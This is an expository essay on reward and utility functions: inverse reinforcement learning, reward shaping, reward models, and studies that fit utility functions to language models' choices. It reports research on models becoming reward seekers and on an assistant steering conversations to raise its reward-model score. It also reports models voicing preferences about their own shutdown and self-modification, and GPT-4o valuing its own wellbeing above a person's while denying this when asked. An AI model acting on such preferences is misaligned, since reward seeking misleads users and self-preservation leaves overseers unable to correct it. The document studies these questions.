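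Not every model responds this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the original finding, since Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in a way that matters, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a language model seek reward.

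In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They checked it against different training set-ups. They argue that measuring these pressures gives researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

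One idea that needs such testing comes from *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a system can succeed at each task either by learning a trick specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. Training on a single task may favor the trick. But if there are a thousand tasks, each trick gets practice on only one of them, while practice at working out what graders want can carry over to all the others. In simulations, a system that at first hardly ever reasoned about reward still ended up doing so if its training was varied enough, though the less often it did so at first, the more variety it took. *Physics of RL* cautions that the model unrealistically assumes that getting better at a task's own tricks doesn't help with reward-seeking.

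If this hypothesis is right, the old argument and the new experiments are consistent. Turner's robot, trained only to put away trash, could easily develop just a collection of habits about trash. A language model trained on thousands of differently graded tasks is under more pressure to learn about grading. Even then, it may pursue something slightly different from reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take similar motivations just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. The name suggests a comparison with evolution, where the difference between what a process selects for and what the resulting organisms want is easiest to see.

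### From evolutionary fitness to human values

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* describes fitness as a measure of how well a strategy suits its environment, with fitter strategies more likely to spread in the next generation. In genetic programming, programs are scored first, and their scores affect which ones are copied. Nobody wrote a fitness function for natural selection, and nothing in nature calculates a score. Some animals leave more offspring than others, and biologists use fitness to summarise how the animals' traits contribute to this difference. Fitness in nature is therefore more like utility on the as-if reading.

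One might still expect evolution to have produced creatures that want whatever raises their fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explained why it would often do better to give them other wants. They separated two functions that designers tend to merge. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life from the outside, and a reward function r is what the agent learns from while it lives. The best reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average across the environments they might face:

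r* = the r that maximizes the expected value of F(life of an agent that learns from r).

This definition allows r* to differ from F. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched through many reward functions in small simulated worlds to find which produced the highest fitness. In one world, fitness depended only on how much the agent ate, and food came in boxes that it had to open. In one version of this world, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent whose reward copied its fitness got no reward for opening boxes then and had no reason to learn how. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it already had the habit when food arrived. An observer who saw only the first half of its life might say that it liked opening boxes.

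In another world, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness again depended only on eating, but the best reward functions also penalized thirst itself. The penalty made up for what a limited learner could not yet know. An agent that understood its world perfectly would not have needed it, since it could have worked out that drinking would let it eat.

Humans are limited learners too. They can like sweet fruit without understanding nutrition and love a child without understanding genetics. If Singh, Lewis and Barto's account applies to us, what people value depends on what helped their ancestors reproduce and on what their ancestors could not work out for themselves. That dependence would not let anyone calculate a person's utilities from fitness. A couple who use contraception because they want to travel are not mistaken about their own preferences, even though a biologist who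 scored their lives by number of descendants would give them a lower score.

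## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about a reward or utility function

The designer of a hospital robot can look up its reward function, but nobody wrote one for people or animals, so an observer has to infer it from their behaviour. Some obstacles to this inference would remain even with unlimited data.

### From behaviour back to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour. They thought this could help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what a natural system is optimizing.

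Suppose that at night no trolleys block the robot's corridor, and the robot can also take a lift straight from the depot to the ward, for a reward of −3. With γ at 0.8, the corridor route has a return of 4.6, as before. The lift has a return of −3 + 0.8 × 10 = 5, so the robot takes the lift.

An observer who sees this every night, but not the rewards, can look for a function under which the robot's action in each state is at least as good as any alternative. Unfortunately, a reward of 0 for everything qualifies, because then no action is better than any other. If the process never ends, so does any other constant c, since every way of behaving has the same return:

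c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Early methods avoided this problem by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant reward functions, but the researchers chose the wide margin rather than observing it, and the robot's own margin is only 0.4.

### Shaping

Even without constants, very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way of constructing them called potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for the end of the trip. Then, for every step from a state s to a state s′, replace the reward R with

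R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here are the robot's rewards with potentials of 2 for the depot, 5 for the corridor and 10 for the ward.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | −1 | −1 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 1 |
| Corridor to ward | −1 | −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 2 |
| Depot to ward by lift | −3 | −3 + 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| Handing over the medicine | 10 | 10 + 0.8 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

The corridor route now has a return of 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, and the lift has a return of 3. Both are exactly 2 lower than before, so the robot still takes the lift. This always happens, because the potentials in the middle of a trip cancel. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards add up to

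[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

If the trip ends at s₃, where the potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does.

Under R, the robot gets its reward for delivering medicine, while under R′ it gets rewards for moving around and nothing for the delivery. No amount of watching its routes would reveal which function it has. R and R′ use the same rule for combining outcomes, whereas the contestant's rival utilities, U and V, needed different rules.

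Watching the robot learn might not reveal its reward function either. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The two correct their estimates by the same amounts throughout learning, and for many ways of choosing actions they behave identically.

Designers use shaping to give a system extra rewards before it reaches its goal. Extra rewards that aren't based on potentials can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. With potentials, riding in a circle earns nothing extra because it ends in the state where it began. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes a proof that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number,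 shaping with potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour if we know nothing about the environment.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what an observer could learn from unlimited evidence of various kinds. In the table, "random errors" means that the agent sometimes picks the worse option, more often when the options are close in value. The observer knows exactly how the errors depend on value.

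| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions with random errors | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Comparisons of whole trips, with random errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons of any parts of trips, with random errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |
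| Comparisons of any parts of trips, without errors | At least the unit, and in some environments almost everything except order and zero |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trips | The unit, and the same gaps as for comparisons of whole trips with random errors |

The last row restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, because these changes to the rewards amount to choosing a new zero and unit for the return. Errors help because their frequency indicates the strength of a preference. If someone always picks the better trip, we learn only the order, but if they pick it 75% of the time, we also learn roughly how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

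A gap is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer for our purpose. Multiplying all rewards by 5 never changes the robot's route, so an unknown unit is harmless for choosing routes. But it matters if we want to add the robot's rewards to another robot's, just as it did when we could not add Ann's utilities to Ben's.

Shaping does not change which route is best, even in a different building, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But if γ rises to 0.9, the corridor scores higher under R, by 6.2 to 6, while the lift still scores higher, by 3 to 2.8, under R′, which we calculated with γ = 0.8. Shaping also matters to anyone who wants to know whether the robot values delivering medicine for its own sake.

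Moving reward between the possible results of an action is more dangerous. By day, trolleys block the robot half the time, and each minute in the corridor has a reward of −1 whether or not it gets through. An observer might instead infer a reward of 3 for getting through and −5 for being blocked. The average is still −1, so both functions recommend the lift by day, at 5 against 3 for the corridor. At night, when the robot always gets through, the inferred function values the corridor route at

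−1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.8,

and a robot trained on it would take the corridor, although the true rewards favour the lift by 5 to 4.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can get as bad as one likes. Wherever the chances of moving between states differ in the new environment, the inferred reward for an action could be any number at all. The result relies on letting rewards depend on where a step leads, which designers can sometimes rule out.

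### A maximizer, a minimizer and a routine

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know this, as with people. They call the process a planner. It includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, and the observer sees only the behaviour that results from applying the planner to the reward function:

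planner(R) = behaviour.

Inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is like solving one equation for two unknowns. For example, if a commuter catches a taxi before early meetings and a bus on other days, four different explanations fit everything the commuter does.

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do: each action they take has a reward of 1, and every other action 0 | Perfectly |
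| The opposite: each action they take has a reward of −1, and every other action 0 | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| To be punctual and save money | Fairly well, with some typical human mistakes |

Most people would pick the last explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation lets us compute the commuter's behaviour. Adding a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever this behaviour does", then produces the first explanation, and similar instructions produce the next two. These three are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be, at least in a programming language that can express such instructions briefly.

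The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the commuter's mistakes in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether the commuter wants to be punctual or late.

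An assistant program that modelled the commuter as choosing as badly as possible might cancel the taxi. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, we cannot rule out that an assistant will do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

If we only want to describe the commuter, it may not matter whether we say the commuter maximizes R or minimizes −R. On Elliott's structural realism, these could be two ways of writing down the same desires, like recording length in metres or as powers of 2. The harm comes from giving −R to a program that maximizes it, because −R explains the commuter's behaviour only if the commuter is minimizing it.

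### Replies

The usual reply is to make assumptions about human error. Many methods assume that people make random errors of the kind in Skalse's table, but human errors are often systematic. If the commuter always underestimates how late the bus will be, these methods will infer that the commuter doesn't much mind being late, and more observations will only increase confidence in that mistake. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built biases such as short-sighted planning into the model and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This can work if the biases in the model match the person's.

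Another reply is to observe the agent in more situations. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can choose the environments could in principle identify a perfectly rational agent's rewards, apart from their zero and unit. In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, observing an agent with suitable random errors at two different discount factors can be enough. In the robot example, R and R′ lead to the same route when γ is 0.8 but different routes when it is 0.9, so observing the robot at both values can distinguish them. An experimenter can change a robot's discount factor, but it is hard to see how anyone could set a person's.

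Neither result answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour. To use those answers, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. We can't check these assumptions by observing more behaviour, whereas a metrologist measuring mass can check an assumption about a balance with a silicon sphere. Evidence from inside the agent might at least show whether it compares outcomes or follows a routine.

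Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. In effect, there are five equally common types of patient, two with good blood pressure and three without. The system has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment. Suppose that a second drug then gives everyone good blood pressure. The system might believe that, of the three types whose blood pressure changed, two would do well only on treatment 1 and the third on neither. Or it might believe that all three would do well only on treatment 0. Both beliefs fit everything observed so far. Under the first, 80% of patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0, so treatment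 1 is better. Under the second, treatment 0 is better, with 80% doing well on it and 40% on treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour does rule out some future choices in other cases.

### Functions that fit everything

The commuter who wants to do exactly what they do is an example of a more general problem. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a post on AI safety, defines a utility function for any agent whatsoever:

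U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

We can fit a utility function over whole histories to any agent by assigning 1 to each step where it acts as it in fact would and 0 to each step where it does anything else. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". So we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that some utility function of this kind fits its behaviour.

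A utility function becomes informative when we restrict what it can depend on. Suppose someone chooses between every pair from a set of four fruits. The six choices allow 64 possible sets of answers. If utility can depend only on the fruit, and no two fruits tie, only 24 of the 64 fit a utility function. With eight fruits, only about one possible set of answers in 6,700 does, so we would learn something from a fit. But if "an apple chosen over a pear" can have a different utility from "an apple chosen over a plum", every set of answers fits again.

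Restrictions can fail gradually as exceptions accumulate. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a LessWrong post, describes a robot programmed to shoot a laser at anything that looks blue. An observer might first think its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. After seeing how the robot treats holograms, the observer could add a clause to cover them. The post compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding so many bends that the curve passes through every point but predicts new ones badly.

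None of this shows that AI systems lack goals. Training that grades results tends to eliminate systems that twitch or run in circles, so a trained system may well have a simple utility function over outcomes. But we have to test this claim about training, because it doesn't follow from the theorems.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to turn this into a measurement. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent if we assume that it is pursuing a goal. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor can go left or right, and there is cheese at one end. Someone who guesses its direction at random gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The score is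 the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score doesn't depend on the utility function's zero or unit. It avoids the triviality problem because the researcher decides in advance what the goal can be about, here the cheese and not the mouse's own movements. Otherwise, any agent without randomness would get the highest possible score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn against applying the measure to the text a language model writes.

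An agent may get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something the researcher didn't think to include as a target. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable.

A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved by making full use of its own abilities:

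(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and let them measure each block as often as they liked with an inaccurate ruler. They tested separately how well each model could estimate heights. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that a model's estimates are good enough for 17 cm, and that its towers average 16.5 cm. The model has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement, so it scores 0.75. Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they measure something about the model. But the researchers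 supplied the goal, so the scores measure how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, not which goals it would have otherwise.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate mazes drawn in text, and trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so the model might have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. However, some matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves, and altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The evidence that the model has an internal map and uses it to choose moves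 is therefore incomplete.

The same experiments suggest how a mistaken goal might appear in behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. A utility function that values only reaching the exit would not predict this behaviour, but one that also gives keys a small value would, and it could then be tested in new mazes.

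### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

Companies that train language models infer reward functions from human choices on a large scale. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

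If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the scores should differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula also makes predictions, which can be wrong. If people also prefer B to a third answer C by 3 to 1, the gaps add up to about 2.2, so they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

The formula depends only on the gap between scores. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit as well as 101.1 and 100, because adding the same number to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Since people only compare answers that respond to the same prompt, we could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the fit. A poem with a score of 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 3.

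This gap is harmless when the scores only help to choose between answers to the same prompt. The training recipe that subtracts the average reward for each prompt also removes the constant. The gap does matter if a company discards every answer below a fixed score. It also matters if an assistant's answers influence what the user asks next, because the assistant could raise its total score by steering the conversation towards prompts with high constants, as the hospital robot could gain by waiting when every minute had a positive reward.

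The actual gaps in utility also depend on why people disagree. A 75% majority for A might mean that everyone finds A slightly better but sometimes picks B, or that three-quarters of people strongly prefer short answers and the rest strongly prefer long ones. The formula gives a gap of 1.1 in both cases. If everyone picks A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even if A is only slightly better.

In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data, varying only their random starting points. The reward models were about equally good at predicting new human comparisons similar to those in the training data. But when a language model learned to get high scores from one of them, its answers changed, and the reward models could then disagree widely about the new answers, sometimes even about whether they had improved. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem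 but did not remove it, because they shared some errors.

In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues compared ten publicly available reward models by having them score every possible answer one token long (a word or part of a word) to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers very differently. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues traced some differences to the language models underlying the reward models. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as "achievement" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". This difference appeared even when the reward models were trained on the same human comparisons with the same procedure.

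Adding a constant for each prompt never changes which answer comes first, so no choice of constants could explain these disagreements. More comparisons of the usual kind might not settle them, because the models already agree fairly well on those. Asking people about the unusual answers on which the models differ would help more.

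## Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models

A reward model turns people's choices between answers into scores. Similar statistical methods can turn a language model's own choices into utilities, if it is asked often enough which of two things it would prefer. Language models are convenient subjects because they will answer hundreds of thousands of questions, and if each question starts a new conversation, they can't recall earlier answers to stay consistent with them.

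### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" for the state of the world it would prefer. The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and presented the pairs in both orders because models sometimes favour one letter.

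The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to ask about. After a random first batch, a program repeatedly fitted utilities to the answers so far and chose new pairs whose estimated utilities were close.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome a noisy utility with an average μ and a spread σ. For each comparison, it is as if the language model drew a utility for both outcomes from their bell curves and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks x over y is then

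P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and that both have a spread of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should pick the horse 76% of the time. If both spreads were 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time.

A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the choices. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for von Neumann and Morgenstern. They derived the gaps between utilities from choices between gambles, but here the gaps come from how consistently the model picks one option over another, and they depend on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve.

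### Signs of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used in the fitting. The utilities fitted to larger language models predicted more of these choices.

Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring the kayak to the horse, the horse to $500, and $500 to the kayak. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

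Another test used lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices between it and other outcomes, then compared this with the average utility of the two prizes. The gap between them was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of each candidate winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances.

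This is better evidence than a good fit alone. The utilities of the prizes came from how inconsistently the model chose between them, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would have derived them from gambles. If the two methods gave different gaps between the utilities, the averages would have been wrong. But the model picks one of two descriptions in both kinds of question, so the test can't reveal a distortion caused by that format.

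When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in either order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. Averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%, and the utilities then predicted other choices much better. But a model with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might answer in the same way. Adding a dollar to one option, as in that example, would help to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

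The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. The method also works when a model plays a character. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So a utility function can fit a set of answers well whether the answers reflect the model's own preferences or those of a character it is playing.

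### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. They asked about different quantities N of each good X, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

If the curves for two countries have the same a, then N lives in the first are worth one life in the second when

N = exp[(b₂ − b₁)/a].

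In the utility function fitted to GPT-4o's choices, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

These rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on (b₂ − b₁)/a. A rate of 10 requires b₂ − b₁ to be 2.3a. If a different set of questions reduced that gap to 1.4a, the rate would fall to about 4, although the two countries would stay in the same order. The curve is also an odd basis for valuing lives, because it implies that saving two lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000.

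### Strengthening one feature at a time

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and A gets better in the respect that made it attractive, the model should still prefer A. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether models do this. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single feature. This made a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from the deepest slump to the mildest. The researchers kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed three checks by GPT-5.5, one of which was whether it could put the shuffled steps back in the intended order.

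Next, they compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, half of them in reverse order. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the steps improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth rate were 45%, the curve would fail because of the drop from 50%, even though win rates would still mostly rise as the steps got better. A model's monotonicity score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. Here are the scores for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

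| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. But the middle-sized model had the highest score in both columns, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more coherent when trained on the output of larger ones.

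When GPT-5.4 had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one about 99% of the time, so the failures do not come from misjudging the ladders. In the clearest failures, then, a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, the deep recession to some third outcome, and the third outcome to the mild recession. The academic who traded contracts with the dean had preferences of the same form.

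The test is strict, because one answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing the worse of two neighbouring steps and a 60% chance of choosing the better one. In 20 independent tries at each, it would choose the better step less often than the worse one about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to zero, which should make repeated answers more alike, so chance probably explains fewer of the failures than this calculation suggests.

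The test is lenient in another respect, because a curve that stays at 0% or 100% all the way up the ladder passes even though the model has not responded to the feature. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of any model, 80.1%, but its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the monotonicity score but reduced the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, from 77.2% to 66.3% for the largest. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

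The ladders are imperfect too. In one check, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to look for steps that changed something besides the intended feature. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six steps that clearly passed. The researchers rejected 22 and kept the other 115 as candidates because the evidence against them was inconclusive. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable responses to an unintended change.

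The models did generally respond to the ladders. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing which step a statement came from significantly improved predictions of new choices. This is roughly what we would see if a utility function described the large differences between outcomes but not the small ones.

### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task itself, which translating a question or adding typing errors does not do. They either told models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or gave them only the question. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some about countries and the rest about 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*.

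Each model's rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. The rankings of world events such as nuclear war changed least, while those of outcomes concerning animals, human lives and the model's own future changed more. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

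Trhlik and colleagues compared exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. An outcome with four times the utility of another in one context could therefore have almost ten times its utility in a different context.

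This figure compares the extremes of five estimates, which would differ somewhat by chance alone. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Mazeika and colleagues used their curves to calculate the number of lives a model would trade, which is different from a ratio of utilities. A ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to 0, which may be why it changed by a factor of 38 or more for about one pair in twenty.

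Even so, context affects the choices more than wording does. In the country experiment, Llama 3.3 70B judged countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between contexts, 10% of the tests that paraphrased the question, and 5% of the tests that changed the sampling randomness.

A model writing a Reddit post might choose what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects. They recommend reporting the context along with each measured utility. By cousin_it's third test, this looks like giving up, because it accepts every reading as valid instead of looking for the error. But engineers also report the temperature at which they measured a metal rod, and nobody considers its length fake. They can do this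 because they know how much the rod expands with each degree, whereas no one has found a comparable rule for converting a utility from one context to another.

### Five ways of asking

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, told models to collect as many points as possible, but attached a penalty, such as being shut down or losing computing power, to one of the options. How severe the penalty must be before a model stops taking the points shows how strongly it prefers to avoid that penalty. They found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and type of penalty, and none in 54.2%. A model that takes the points whatever the penalty might have no preference against being shut down, or it might just be following the instruction to collect points.

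The contrast with *Utility Engineering* is hard to interpret because the two studies used different outcomes, models and questions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the outcomes and models the same and varied only the question. It presented eight models with 15 outcomes, five times in each of five question formats. All the outcomes concerned the model itself, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations.

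| Format | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two described states |
| Numerical trade-off | Collect points until a cost, graded in numbers, is too high |
| Verbal trade-off | The same, with the cost graded in words |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth another |
| Self-prediction | Predict which of two options it will pick |

Suppose one model minds repetitive work much more than the other models do. If this shows up in all five formats, Hung's analysis attributes it to the model. If it shows up only in forced choices, the analysis attributes it to the combination of model and format. The variance (a measure of how much scores differ) was 0.0279 for the first kind of difference and 0.1963 for the second, so the share that depended on the format was

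0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

Noisy data could explain some of this. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

The same figures show how well a model's distinctive preferences among the 15 outcomes would carry over to a new set of formats. The measure, called the generalisability coefficient, runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For k formats with five repeats each, it is

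0.0279 / [0.0279 + 0.1963/k + 0.3279/(5k)],

where 0.3279 is the variance between repeats of the same question. With five formats, the coefficient is 0.348. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, researchers would need about 38 formats. Asking the same five questions more often would help little, because extra repeats shrink only the last term.

Averaged over the models, forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two trade-offs had a correlation of 0.86. But forced choice and the numerical trade-off had a correlation of only 0.01, compared with an average of 0.20 between different gambling tasks in people. The correlation between forced choice and the verbal trade-off was −0.29, though Hung notes that accidentally reversing the verbal scale could have caused this. The estimate of 38 formats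 assumes that new formats would differ from each other about as much as these five do, so dozens of variations on forced choice would not be enough.

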